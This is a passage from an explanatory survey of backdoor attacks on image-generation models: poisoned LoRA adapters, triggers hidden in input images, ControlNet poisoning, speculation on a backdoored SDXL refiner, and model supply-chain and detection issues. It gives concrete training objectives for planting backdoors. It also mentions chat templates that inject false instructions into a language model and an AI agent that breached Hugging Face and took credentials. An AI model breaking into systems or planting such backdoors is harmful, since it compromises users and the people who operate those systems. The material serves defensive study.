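Someone who tests each file separately would therefore see almost nothing wrong. At the rates in the table, 50 pictures made with one adapter would have a 76% to 91% chance of including the target at least once. But one or two odd pictures in 50 look like ordinary mistakes, and the tester would have no reason to suspect a second file.

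Testing combinations of adapters takes far more work than testing each one individually. A collection of 100 adapters contains 100 × 99/2 = 4,950 pairs. At 50 pictures per test, checking the adapters individually takes 5,000 pictures, and checking every pair takes 247,500. A collection of 868,069 adapters would contain about 377 billion pairs. A sharing site could not test them all, even though some pairs would not fit the same base model, but it could start with the combinations that people use.

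The victim has to choose both of the attacker's files, as with the two-part backdoor CBACT2I. Nearly every picture then shows the target, so the victim will quickly notice that something is wrong. They might blame an ordinary clash between two adapters, remove one and never suspect an attack.

### How a poisoned adapter could spread

Chen, Li and colleagues studied what happens after a user downloads a poisoned adapter. Their attack, PoisonLoRA, has two versions. The first trains a new LoRA to imitate an existing one and uses fewer than 20 pictures to link an everyday word to a target. For example, "sportswear" produces clothes with a Nike logo, and another common word puts a web address on the picture. The second version edits the key and value matrices of an existing LoRA so that a secret code has the same effect as a forbidden word. Like EvilEdit, this version needs no pictures, and the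 edit took 17 seconds.

Across 20 combinations of LoRA and target, success rates ranged from 84.8% to 100%. The logo results need a small correction because the clean base model already drew a Nike logo in 13.8% of pictures when the prompt mentioned sportswear. With harmless LoRAs, it drew the logo in 4% to 11% of pictures.

The attacker doesn't know which base model the victim uses or what strength they will choose. PoisonLoRA therefore trains for bad conditions. Write Δ for the LoRA's update BA, and L for a loss that covers both the backdoor and normal behaviour. The attacker looks for the Δ that minimises

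the largest value of L(W + s · (Δ + δ)) over all disturbances δ of size at most ρ

Here δ is a small change to the LoRA's weights. If the victim's base model differs from the attacker's by a matrix D, the effect is the same as changing Δ by D/s, so a backdoor that still works after small changes to Δ also works on slightly different base models. Finding the worst δ exactly would take too long, so the researchers approximate it with a single step in the direction that increases the loss fastest.

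The study warns that a user could merge a poisoned LoRA with others and publish the result, unknowingly passing the backdoor to people who download the new file. To simulate this, the researchers merged a poisoned LoRA with harmless ones, one after another. After each of the second to fifth merges, the backdoor still worked in all 100 test pictures, for both the logo and the web address.

This shows that a backdoor can survive a chain of merges. It doesn't show that a backdoor has spread among users, because the researchers did the merging themselves, kept their poisoned files private and deleted them afterwards. As evidence that a new upload can attract users, they report that harmless LoRAs they published gained more than 100 downloads within 24 hours.

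The result also depends on how people merge files. If every merge averaged two files equally, the poisoned file's share would fall to 1/2 after the first merge and 1/32 after the fifth. In the study's tests of adapter strength, the web-address backdoor failed completely at half strength in four LoRAs, so the merges in the chain must have kept the poisoned update close to full strength. A user who averages files would probably disable this backdoor without knowing it.

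### Changing the adapter's strength

The table shows how strength affected a line-art LoRA that hides the web address. The last column covers prompts that contain the LoRA's activation word but not the backdoor's trigger.

| Strength | Target appears with the trigger | Target appears without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 4% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 64% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 98% | 2% |
| 1.2 | 96% | 16% |
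| 1.5 | 86% | 66% |

This backdoor is reliable and well hidden only in a narrow range around full strength. At strength 1.5, two thirds of ordinary pictures carried the web address. A tester could therefore turn the strength up to reveal the backdoor, though this doesn't work for every backdoor. In the version that adds the Nike logo, the logo appeared without the trigger in at most 10% of pictures at any strength. Lowering the strength also affected this version less, and it still worked 32% to 54% of the time at half strength.

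Setting a LoRA's strength too high can also make a backdoor less reliable. In a LoRA for 3D-style images, a backdoor that produced bloody pictures worked 98% of the time at full strength but only 36% at a strength of 1.5. LoRango was more consistent, with a success rate between 81% and 99% when its researchers varied the adapters' strength, the guidance, the picture size and the number of sampling steps.

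### Other adapters and other base models

Merging in a harmless adapter weakens these backdoors but seldom removes them. Chen, Li and colleagues merged a poisoned oil-painting LoRA with a harmless one for anime-style characters. When the two had equal weight, the web address appeared in 97.6% of pictures whose prompts contained both the trigger and the poisoned LoRA's activation word. The rate fell to 75.2% when the harmless LoRA had 1.5 times the weight. Without any activation word, the rate was 29.4%, so the backdoor worked best for people who used the LoRA as intended.

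LoRango's pairs still worked 87% to 99% of the time alongside four unrelated adapters. MasqLoRA's test instead combined several backdoored adapters. With four loaded, the object backdoors worked 91.6% of the time and the style backdoors 65.5%. Ordinary pictures also matched their prompts noticeably less well, which might make a user remove some of the files.

Changing the base model made little difference as long as the new one belonged to the same family. Chen, Li and colleagues trained their adapters on DreamShaper, a popular descendant of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and tested them on seven other models, where the backdoors worked 83% to 100% of the time. LoRango's SDXL adapters worked 95% to 100% of the time on RealVisXL, a modified version of SDXL, without retraining.

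An adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.5 doesn't fit SDXL, so an attacker targeting another model family has to train a new file, and the same method may not work. *LoRango* compares its attack with MasqLoRA on two models whose denoising networks are transformers, using 20 pictures per test. On Stable Diffusion 3, LoRango succeeded 19 times and MasqLoRA 4 times. On FLUX, LoRango succeeded 16 times and MasqLoRA 5 times. MasqLoRA's original experiments used only the older U-Net models, so its low scores may partly reflect settings that weren't adapted to transformers.

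## Triggers hidden in an input image, and the SDXL refiner

Many people give an image model a picture as well as a prompt, such as a sketch to turn into a painting or a photo to restyle. If the model has a backdoor, the trigger can be in the picture and the prompt can be ordinary.

### How a picture enters the model

Image-to-image generation starts partway through the denoising process. The software encodes the picture as a latent, adds noise up to a chosen step t, and runs the sampler from there. The user chooses the starting step with a setting called strength. At a strength of 0.2, the sampler starts at step 200 of 1,000. With Stable Diffusion's usual noise schedule, the picture's weight, √ᾱ_t, and the noise's weight, √(1 − ᾱ_t), are:

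| Strength | Weight on the picture | Weight on the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.98 |

At low strength, the model keeps the input image's composition and redraws the details, but at high strength little more than rough shapes and colours remain. The SDXL refiner, which Podell and colleagues trained on only the 200 lowest noise levels, can process the base model's output in the same way at strengths up to about 0.2.

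Other models receive the picture as a separate input at every step, so noise never covers it. Models that fill in missing parts of an image often work this way, and so does ControlNet, an add-on that guides the composition.

### Parasite hides the target inside the picture

The attack in *Parasite* (2025) conceals a small image of the target in the picture that the user uploads. It uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to very fine. For a picture x and a target y, the altered picture is

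x′ = IDCT(DCT(x) + λ · f(x, y))

f determines which wave patterns change and by how much, λ scales the whole change, and IDCT turns the result back into pixels. The hidden image was easy to notice at λ = 0.25 and almost invisible below 0.1. At 0.01, the network apparently could not detect it, and training damaged the model.

BadDiffusion's loss assumes that the attacker pastes a fixed trigger over the image, so it doesn't suit this design. The researchers instead changed the noise value that the network has to predict. For a poisoned sample, with x′_t as the noisy version of x′, that value is

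ε_y = (x′_t − √ᾱ_t · y)/√(1 − ᾱ_t)

This is the noise that would have produced x′_t if the original picture had been y, so an ordinary sampler that subtracts it will estimate y as the finished image.

Suppose a pixel is 0.5 in the uploaded picture and −1 in the target, at a step where √ᾱ_t = 0.8 and √(1 − ᾱ_t) = 0.6. If the random noise is 0, the noisy pixel is 0.4. A clean network should predict 0, but the backdoored one learns to predict (0.4 + 0.8)/0.6 = 2. The sampler then estimates the finished pixel as (0.4 − 0.6 × 2)/0.8 = −1, the target's value.

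The researchers tested the attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Realistic Vision 4.0, a model derived from it. These are the success rates:

| Target | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Realistic Vision 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed picture of a hat | 99.1% | 98.4% |
| Chinese characters from the training set | 98.1% | 99.5% |
| New Chinese characters | 97.6% | 98.1% |

In the most unusual result, in the last row, the network learned to reveal whatever character was hidden in the picture, so an attacker could choose a new target after releasing the model. The tests covered only line drawings such as letters, numbers and Chinese characters, so they don't show whether the attack could reveal a hidden photograph.

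The attack worked with a poison rate of 5% and one pass through the data. The FID for ordinary pictures hardly changed. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it was 51.2 before the attack and between 50.1 and 51.4 afterwards, depending on the target. At a poison rate of 45%, image quality dropped sharply.

How well the backdoor works depends heavily on the user's strength setting. The target was clear at a strength of 0.2 and began to blend into the background at 0.4 and 0.6. Above 0.8 it disappeared, probably because noise had obscured the faint hidden image. The backdoor might therefore fail when a victim wants a large change to their picture.

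The experiments used SDXL only to generate the 20,000 clean training images, so the results do not show whether the attack works on SDXL.

### Gungnir uses a style as the trigger

*Gungnir* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses the style of the uploaded picture as the trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to hide anything in it. In the paper's main test, a picture in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* made the model produce a fixed target image.

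Ordinary training on pairs of styled pictures and targets failed to plant the backdoor and damaged the model. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the network to predict

r = x_t − i

where x_t is the noisy latent of the styled picture and i is the latent of the target. Subtracting r removes some of the original picture and adds some of the target.

This value is less exact than Parasite's. For the pixel in the example above, r is 0.4 − (−1) = 1.4, and the sampler estimates the finished pixel as (0.4 − 0.6 × 1.4)/0.8 = −0.55, which is 70% of the way from the original value to the target. The shift towards the target gets smaller as the noise decreases.

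Using the new training value at every timestep made the model produce the target whatever picture it received. At the noisiest steps, x_t contains almost none of the style, so the network learned to treat noise as the trigger. Zhang and colleagues solved this by training the backdoor only on the less noisy steps, up to a limit T_b, while training normal behaviour on all timesteps. Raising T_b increased the success rate but also the risk that ordinary pictures would activate the backdoor.

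The attacked models were Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Realistic Vision 4.0. SDXL was again used only to help make the data. With IP-Adapter, an add-on that copies the style of a reference picture, it generated 5,000 images in each of four styles.

With a poison rate of 5%, Gungnir succeeded 61.5% of the time in the paper's main comparison, compared with 99.5% for VillanDiffusion and 97.3% for RickRolling. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model often failed to preserve the picture's style during processing, so the trigger was lost. The success rate rose when they used IP-Adapter to preserve the style. The inexact training value may also have contributed to the low success rate.

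The backdoor also worked when people asked for the style in a text prompt, because the half-finished picture then contained the trigger. This makes the attack easier to set off but also much easier to discover, because Van Gogh is a popular style and people who asked for it would notice if they repeatedly got the same unrelated picture.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on pictures in five styles, including the trigger style. The backdoor remained after a limited amount of this training. They concluded that removing it completely would take far more data and computing power than planting it had.

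### Why Elijah and TERD found nothing

Both papers report a 0% detection rate for two detectors, Elijah and TERD. The tests seem to have favored the defender, because for each type of trigger the detectors received 50 images containing the trigger, along with their captions and the resulting target images.

But Elijah and TERD were poor choices for this test, because they try to reconstruct a trigger in the starting noise. According to Zhang and colleagues, TERD assumes that a poisoned sample has the form

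x_t = a · x_0 + b · ε + c · r

where r is a fixed trigger and a, b and c vary with the timestep. Neither new attack has such a pattern to reconstruct. Parasite makes a different change to each picture, and Gungnir adds nothing to a picture that is already in the right style. In the same comparison, Elijah detected TrojDiff 100% of the time and VillanDiffusion 98% of the time, and both of those attacks can use a fixed pattern.

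The zeros therefore show that these two tools don't cover triggers in input images, but are only weak evidence that such triggers are hard to detect in general.

*DADet* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for input images that got much better results. It runs the model several times on the same picture with different noise, stopping after two sampling steps each time to record the model's early estimate of the finished image. If the picture is clean, these estimates are blurry, differ from one another and somewhat resemble the input, but if it contains a trigger, they all resemble the target. The detector multiplies the estimates' distance from the input by their similarity to one another and flags the picture if the result is too high.

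Yu and colleagues tested a detector against three attacks on models that fill in missing parts of images. The attacks included versions of BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion that they adapted to put the trigger in the input image. At least 97% of the images the detector flagged contained a trigger, and it caught at least 99% of the images with triggers.

The detection method was not tested on Parasite or Gungnir, and it may not transfer to either. It examines the model at about step 960, where ordinary image-to-image generation would give the uploaded picture a weight of only 0.09. Parasite's trigger stopped working well before the noise reached that level. Gungnir's backdoor isn't trained on the noisiest steps, so the model's early estimates would probably look normal. A detector for these attacks would have to examine later, less noisy steps.

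### A logo in the control image

ControlNet lets a user guide the composition with a control image, such as a drawing of an object's edges or a stick figure in a certain pose. It is a separate network, ε_φ, whose output changes the prediction of the frozen denoising network:

ε̂ = ε_θ(z_t, t) + ε_φ(z_t, t, c)

Here c is the control image, and the prompt is left out for simplicity. Lapid and Dubin (2025), in *Losing Control*, showed that poisoned training data can plant a backdoor in ε_φ without changing the original model. They put their company's logo in the bottom right corner of some photos, covering 10% of each, and ran the usual edge detector. They paired the resulting edge drawings with a single explicit image and trained with the standard loss, which made the logo's outline the trigger.

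An output counted as a success if a classifier labeled it explicit and it resembled the target closely enough. A later version of the study added SDXL, according to the summary in Papernotes' *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion*. The table combines the results for edge drawings.

| Training images | Model | 1% poison | 5% poison | 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 91% | 100% | 89% |
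| ImageNet | Stable Diffusion 2 | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| ImageNet | SDXL | 8% | 61% | 78% |
| CelebA-HQ faces | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 64% | 96% | 96% |
| CelebA-HQ faces | Stable Diffusion 2 | 98% | 74% | 92% |
| CelebA-HQ faces | SDXL | 11% | 100% | 84% |

Lapid and Dubin report in their conclusion a success rate of over 90% at a poison rate of 1%. That is roughly right for three of the four combinations they first tested, but the success rate for faces on Stable Diffusion 1.5 was 64%, and the attack did far worse on SDXL. The training sets had only 1,000 images, so 1% means about ten poisoned ones. The success rates also rise and fall without a clear pattern. On Stable Diffusion 2, for example, 1% poison worked better on faces than 5% did. Each test used 100 images, so chance differences between the images could explain a gap of several percentage points but hardly one of 24. The outcome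 therefore probably varies a good deal between training runs.

The experiment also gave the attacker help that the paper's assumptions rule out. The attacker is assumed to supply data and take no part in training, but the researchers stopped training once the backdoor worked on every image in a validation set. A victim who didn't know about the backdoor couldn't do that. The procedure better fits an attacker who trains a ControlNet and then publishes it, which the paper also considers.

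Users can set how strongly ControlNet affects the picture. Below a setting of 0.4, the backdoor almost never worked, and above 0.5 it quickly became reliable in most tests. Turning ControlNet down would therefore disable the attack, but it would also weaken the control the user wanted.

The remedy that Lapid and Dubin propose is clean fine-tuning. The defender freezes the denoising network and trains the ControlNet further on trusted data, with a learning rate a tenth of the one used in the attack. Papernotes gives these results:

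| Training images | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ faces | 96% | 25% |
| ImageNet | 100% | 93% |

The suggested explanation is that pictures of faces are similar enough to push the weights in a consistent direction, which overwrites the backdoor, while ImageNet's pictures are too varied to do this. If so, clean fine-tuning works worst for the general-purpose ControlNets that most people would want. Even with faces, a quarter of the triggered pictures still showed the target.

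SDXL's resistance at a poison rate of 1% remains unexplained. The refiner, which Papernotes mentions as a possible factor, seems unlikely to contribute, because a clean refiner changes details and could hardly turn a finished explicit picture into the one the user asked for.

### Could the SDXL refiner contain a backdoor?

No published attack appears to have modified the SDXL refiner. The attacks in Lin and colleagues' benchmark do not target it, and the SDXL experiments described so far involve the base model or add-ons.

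The closest published case is DIFF2, from *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing* (2024). Some systems protect an image classifier by first passing each picture through a diffusion model, which adds noise and then removes it to erase harmful alterations. DIFF2 plants a backdoor in that diffusion model, so that it moves pictures containing a trigger towards a distribution chosen by the attacker. Like the refiner, the tampered model receives a nearly finished picture and is supposed to return a cleaner version.

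A clean refiner can't change much. At step 200, the noise has a weight of 0.50 and the picture 0.87. Averaged over 8 × 8 latent values, which cover 64 × 64 pixels, the noise largely cancels out and shrinks to about 0.06, while the picture keeps its weight. The composition is therefore still clear in the network's input, and the network has learned to preserve it.

The noise level would not prevent a tampered refiner from replacing the whole image. The sampler subtracts whatever noise the network predicts, and Parasite's formula gives a prediction that leads to the target from any starting picture. Parasite's target was also clearest at a strength of 0.2, the upper end of the refiner's range, although that test used Stable Diffusion 1.5.

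Planting such a backdoor might still be harder than planting one in the base model. Pan and colleagues (STEDiff) found that only some timesteps are critical for planting a backdoor, and the refiner runs only the last fifth of all timesteps. MasqLoRA gave extra weight to the noisiest steps because they determine the composition, and the refiner never runs those. Gungnir shows that a backdoor trained only on less noisy steps can work but may be unreliable.

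The trigger could reach the refiner in several ways:

- A word in the prompt would be available at every step, since the refiner normally receives the same prompt as the base model.
- A subject or style in the base model's picture could act as the trigger, as in Gungnir.
- A tampered base model could leave a faint pattern in the latent for the refiner to recognise, but the victim would then need both tampered models.

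A trigger in the base model's starting noise would be a poor choice because the base model removes most of that noise before the refiner runs.

Tampering with only the refiner's text encoder would probably change the image very little. If the encoder replaced "dog" with "cat", the refiner's clean denoising network would still receive an almost finished picture of a dog. It might change the fur or the eyes but would be unlikely to draw a different animal. An attacker who wanted a large change would have to retrain the denoising network.

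Small targets would suit the refiner best. A backdoored refiner could add a logo, change the lettering on a sign or give people different faces. Users expect the refiner to alter faces and detailed backgrounds, so they might not suspect these changes. Replacing the whole picture would be far more obvious, particularly in software that shows the base model's result first.

A backdoor in the refiner also has no effect on people who skip that stage. Users can test the refiner by generating a picture with the base model alone, then running the refiner on the same latent and comparing the two pictures. A large change in content would suggest that the refiner is the cause, but this test finds a backdoor only if the prompt or picture contains the trigger.

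## Why openly released checkpoints make these attacks practical

Most of the attacks described so far start from an openly released checkpoint, which gives the attacker several advantages.

### What an open release gives an attacker

The attacker can edit the weights directly, as EvilEdit does in one second. Customers of a closed service can't, because the service keeps the weights on its own servers.

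The attacker also gets a clean model to imitate, which RickRolling and BadT2I use to keep ordinary pictures almost unchanged.

An attacker can start from a model the developer has already pretrained, and planting a backdoor can take little enough compute to run on a consumer graphics card, as with BadBlocks. The tampered model also keeps the original's abilities, so people have a reason to use it.

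Licences often let people modify a model and share the result. Stability AI's original download page for *stable-diffusion-2-1* has the tag "openrail++", a licence that allows this if people pass on its restrictions on harmful use. Those restrictions won't stop an attacker, and the permission makes modified copies normal on sharing sites.

People are also used to downloading modified copies of models. According to its *Changelog*, Hugging Face added a "Base only" filter in May 2026 that hides fine-tuned models, adapters, merges and compressed versions. Without the filter, search results mix original models with versions that other people have changed.

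### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 2.1

The download page for Stable Diffusion 2.1 was still online on 24 September 2025, and the page for Stability AI's 512-pixel version, *stable-diffusion-2-1-base*, was still online on 26 September. Later that year, users began reporting "not found" errors for both models, for version 2.0 and for its inpainting model, which fills in missing parts of a picture.

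In *Repository Not Found for url*, a student under the name xzhang14 describes a course exercise that failed because it could not download the version 2.0 base model. The error message includes a request ID whose timestamp corresponds to 15 December 2025, so the models probably disappeared between late September and mid-December.

Stability AI may have deleted the repositories or made them private. According to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, outsiders who visit a private repository get a 404 error, so they cannot tell which happened.

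The company's reasons for the withdrawal are known only second-hand. lzwjava's *Stability AI Removed Stable Diffusion Repository*, an AI-generated answer on a personal website, attributes it to Stability AI's wish to offer fewer models and prepare for the EU's AI Act. This is weak evidence because the answer refers to a company statement on Hugging Face without quoting it. The answer also reports that the GitHub code repository disappeared, and that the developers of a popular image-generation program switched their installer to another person's copy of the code.

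Stable Diffusion 2.1 was still easy to find in 2026. Microsoft's model catalogue listed it in March. In April, an account called webui offered a copy, *stable-diffusion-2-1*, with no model card or download count. In July, Hugging Face still hosted a version of 2.1-base that it had converted for Apple hardware. In September, a private account on Hugging Face offered another copy of 2.1-base, with the original model card, to anyone who agreed to share their contact details.

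Nothing in these listings suggests tampering, but users now have to trust people they don't know. In a forum thread called *Stable Diffusion 2.1*, one user asked whether anyone could "bring back, restore, or recreate" the model, and a helper pointed to a list of copies. A recreated model would be especially hard to check because its weights would differ from the original's even if its maker were honest.

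Something similar had already happened with version 1.5. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, aki0327 asked for help with a failed download, and another user replied that the original repository was gone and recommended a different one with the same content.

### Comparing a copy with the original

A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, always produces 64 characters, and changing a single weight in the file produces a completely different hash. If a copy's hash matches the original's, the user has the file that Stability AI published, whoever supplied it.

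The original's hash has to come from a source independent of the copy, such as a file downloaded before the withdrawal, an archived page that shows the hash, or another site's records. The sharing site Civitai identifies its models by SHA-256 hash, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Users had re-uploaded models that Civitai had removed, giving them names such as "Test model". The new names hid what the files were, but an unchanged file would still have its old hash.

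The archived listing from September 2025 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 is not enough to verify a copy, because it shows file names, sizes and the abbreviated ID of the latest change, 5cae40e, but no SHA-256 hashes. A matching size of 5.21 GB is weak evidence, since an attacker can change the weights without changing the file's size. The change ID doesn't help much either, because uploading the same files to a new repository creates a new ID.

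A different hash does not prove tampering. Stability AI's repository contained the same weights in two file formats, each with its own hash. A 5.21 GB file can hold about 1.3 billion weights at four bytes each. Storing them at two bytes each would halve the file's size and change its hash, but the model would work almost identically. A user with a trusted copy can check for tampering by loading both files and comparing the weights, which should differ only by rounding.

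Users without a trusted copy can still check the text encoder by comparing its weights with OpenCLIP's release, which they should match. This could expose an attack like RickRolling, but it would not reveal a backdoor in the denoising network, which Stability AI trained itself.

If no trusted hash or file of the original checkpoint remains, matching hashes show only that the surviving copies are identical, and they could all come from one tampered upload. Matching hashes are better evidence that the copies are authentic if unconnected people saved them before the original disappeared.

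Hashes are even less useful for derivative models. Ordinary fine-tuning can change most of a network's weights, so a fine-tuned model normally differs from its parent. Users can only compare their copy's hash with that of the file the creator uploaded, and a match cannot show whether the creator planted a backdoor.

### The SDXL refiner and the rest of the pipeline

SDXL users may have to check several files. The refiner has its own repository, which Hugging Face listed with 1.23 million downloads in April 2025. Someone who uses it may combine parts from several sources:

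| Part | Possible source | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL base model | Stability AI, or someone who modified it | Stability AI's file, if the download is meant to be an exact copy |
| SDXL refiner | Stability AI, or someone who copied it | Stability AI's file |
| Replacement image decoder | Another developer | That developer's release |
| ControlNet | A research group or a hobbyist | The creator's release |
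| LoRA | A stranger on a sharing site | Usually only the stranger's own upload |

The refiner can contain a backdoor even if the base model is clean, and each additional file increases the risk. If each of five files had an independent 1% chance of containing a backdoor, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. The 1% is illustrative because nobody knows the real rate.

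SDXL's refiner uses the same type of text encoder as one of the base model's two, so software can save memory by loading that encoder once for both models. It can share the image decoder in the same way. A tampered encoder or decoder from the base model would then affect the refiner too, even if the refiner's own download was clean.

### When an old account name becomes available again

Programs often download models automatically by account and model name, such as stabilityai/stable-diffusion-2-1. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Palo Alto Networks' security research group Unit 42, showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* that this can be dangerous when the account no longer exists.

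When someone deleted a Hugging Face account, its name became available again. Someone else could register the name and upload a different model under the old path, and any program that still used that path would download the new model.

The change is hardest to notice if the original owner moved the model to another account before deleting the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old path to the new one, so downloads still work. The redirect stops when a new owner creates a model at the old path, and users then receive that model without an error.

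Saraf and Balassiano tested whether an attacker could replace a model by registering the name of a Hugging Face account that no longer existed. Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry both offered models from such accounts. The researchers registered the account names, uploaded their own models and gained access to the machines that ran them. Their models contained malicious code, but the same method could deliver a model with backdoored weights. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names that could be reused in this way.

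This attack requires the account name to become free, so Stability AI's removal of the Stable Diffusion 2.1 repositories does not by itself make it possible. As long as the company keeps its "stabilityai" account, nobody else can publish under that name without breaking into the account. If the company deleted or renamed the account, every program that still requests the old models could be at risk.

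Hugging Face might block the name in that case, because it has a list of popular names that people can't register again. The security company Legit Security had found the same weakness in renamed accounts in 2023. *Tens of Thousands of Developers Were Potentially Impacted* describes how the company's researchers took over "sberbank-ai", the former name of an account whose models had more than 250,000 downloads. Hugging Face added that name to its list only after they reported it. According to Security Boulevard's *Legit Discovers AI Jacking Vulnerability in Popular Hugging Face AI Platform* (2023), Hugging Face maintained the list by hand and rejected advice to adopt a system like GitHub's.

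If a public repository was cloned more than 100 times in the week before its owner renamed the account, GitHub permanently retires the old combination of account and repository name, according to GitHub's *Renaming an organization*.

It is unclear whether Hugging Face has changed its policy since 2025. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* reported that Google had begun daily scans for models whose accounts no longer exist, but mentioned no fix by Hugging Face. Saraf and Balassiano wrote that the risk remained. Hugging Face's changelog for June 2026 has no entry about deleted names, but the policy could have changed in another month.

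### Malicious code and backdoored numbers

PyTorch, the software behind most image models, long saved weights in pickle, a format whose files can run code when loaded. The safetensors format removes this risk. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, a safetensors file contains a short description of its contents followed by raw numbers, with nothing to execute.

In March 2023, two consultants spent a week reviewing the safetensors software for the research group EleutherAI (Trail of Bits, *EleutherAI Security Assessment*, 2023). According to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, the results allowed EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Stability AI to start making safetensors their standard format.

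A safetensors file can store a tampered weight matrix as easily as a clean one, because the format includes no check on how the weights affect the model's behavior. Converting a backdoored pickle file to safetensors would remove any malicious code but leave the backdoor in the weights intact.

Hugging Face's scanners also look mainly for code. The site checks every file for malware whenever someone changes a repository, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. It also lists the functions that a pickle file would load (*Pickle Scanning*) and uses outside scanners (*Third-party scanner*). The original page for Stable Diffusion 2.1 listed eight functions for one pickle file and labeled the safetensors files "Safe". That label does not mean that anyone had tested the model for hidden triggers.

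Safetensors protects only the weights file, but a repository can contain other files. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026) describes flaws in Diffusers, a widely used library for running image models, that could let code elsewhere in a repository run without the user's permission. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in May 2026.

Even converting models to safetensors created a risk. In 2024, the security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could use Hugging Face's conversion service to replace other people's models. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes a weakness in one of Hugging Face's security features.

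### What investigators have found on sharing sites

Confirmed attacks on model-sharing sites have mostly relied on malicious code. In 2024, the security company JFrog flagged around 100 models on Hugging Face, about a fifth of which could give an outsider remote access to the user's computer. Security researchers may have uploaded some of them as tests.

Several larger cases followed in 2026. That spring, someone copied the description of an OpenAI privacy tool and added a script that stole data from Windows computers. *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the attackers may have inflated that number to make the page look trustworthy.

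In September and October, Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories on Hugging Face, with more than 32,000 downloads in total. According to *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026), the most popular one contained no model, only a program that used the victim's computer to mine cryptocurrency. Hugging Face's automatic checks had not flagged it.

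*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November a researcher called Root0ne scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, downloaded 2,428 times in total. Two files had a Windows program attached after the weights. The other three had altered chat templates, the small programs that format a conversation before a language model reads it. These templates inserted false instructions when a user's message contained a phrase such as "What is".

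Those three models behaved much like backdoored ones, because an ordinary phrase set off a hidden behaviour. But anyone could find the instructions by reading the template and remove them without changing the weights, whereas a backdoor in the weights has no readable instructions.

None of these cases involved a confirmed backdoor in an image model's weights. The investigations looked for harmful programs and instructions, so their results, including the five repositories that Root0ne found, are little help in estimating how common such backdoors are. Malware also tends to leave evidence, such as stolen passwords or a suddenly busy processor, while a backdoored image model might only produce an odd picture now and then.

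An attacker could also try to replace models by breaking into the sharing site. In July 2026, an AI agent system got into Hugging Face's internal systems and obtained several credentials. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) reported that the company had found no evidence of changes to public models but was still investigating.

### Version pinning and signatures

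Users can protect themselves against later changes to a model by pinning it, which means setting their software to download the version with a specific full commit hash instead of the newest files under the model's name. If someone takes over the name and uploads a different model, the download will fail because the old hash will not exist there. Hugging Face recommends pinning, according to Legit Security.

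Someone who pins a backdoored model will keep getting the backdoored model. Pinning also can't bring back a model that its owner has removed, so Saraf and Balassiano recommend keeping a checked copy in trusted storage. The staff of the course with the broken exercise eventually did something similar by adding a local copy of Stable Diffusion 2.0.

A digital signature can show who published a file. The publisher hashes each of the model's files and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the publisher signed the list and that the files still match it. People can include the signature when they copy the model, so it remains useful after the original page disappears.

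A signature from Stability AI would have solved much of the problem with copies of Stable Diffusion 2.1, but the September 2025 listing shows no separate signature file. Hugging Face lets users sign changes to a repository, which shows who made them. But if a stranger uploads a copy and signs that change, the signature identifies the stranger, not the model's original developer.

Even a valid signature from the original developer does not prove that a model is free of backdoors, because a developer that unknowingly trained on poisoned data would still sign the resulting model.

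Developers also have to protect their accounts, because a thief could use a stolen access token to replace a model. Since June 2026, Hugging Face has let developers publish from automated systems without storing a long-lived token, according to its changelog.

### Open weights also help defenders

Anyone can test an open checkpoint with as many prompts as they like, examine its internal layers and compare it with its parent checkpoint. Much of the research on backdoors depends on this access. Defenders can use a clean parent to look for suspicious changes, though attackers can also use it to hide a backdoor.

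Users of a hosted model see only their prompts and the resulting images. The company or a malicious employee could change the weights or secretly rewrite prompts, and users would have no file to compare. A hosted service may also run someone else's open checkpoint, as Saraf and Balassiano's tests showed, so people who avoid downloads may still use a tampered model.

When someone discovers a problem in a hosted model, the company can replace the model for all its users at once, but the developer of an open model can't. Copies of Stable Diffusion 2.1 remained online for months after Stability AI withdrew it, and a backdoored checkpoint could also stay in circulation.

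## How backdoored models are detected and repaired

A matching hash or a valid signature shows where a file came from, but someone who downloads a fine-tuned model still has to find out how it behaves. Defenders can search the model for a trigger before using it, check each prompt while the model runs, or try to disable the backdoor.

### Reconstructing a trigger in the noise

Three defences from 2024, Elijah, TERD and Diff-Cleanse, use a model's weights to search for a pattern in the starting noise that activates a backdoor.

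BadDiffusion's loss shows why such a search can work. At the noisiest step, the input contains almost none of the image, so a clean network given noise ε plus a pattern r should predict nearly all of it, ε + r, as noise. A backdoored network given its trigger has learned to predict only about ε + r/2. Averaging the outputs over many random draws of ε leaves r for the clean network and r/2 for the backdoored one.

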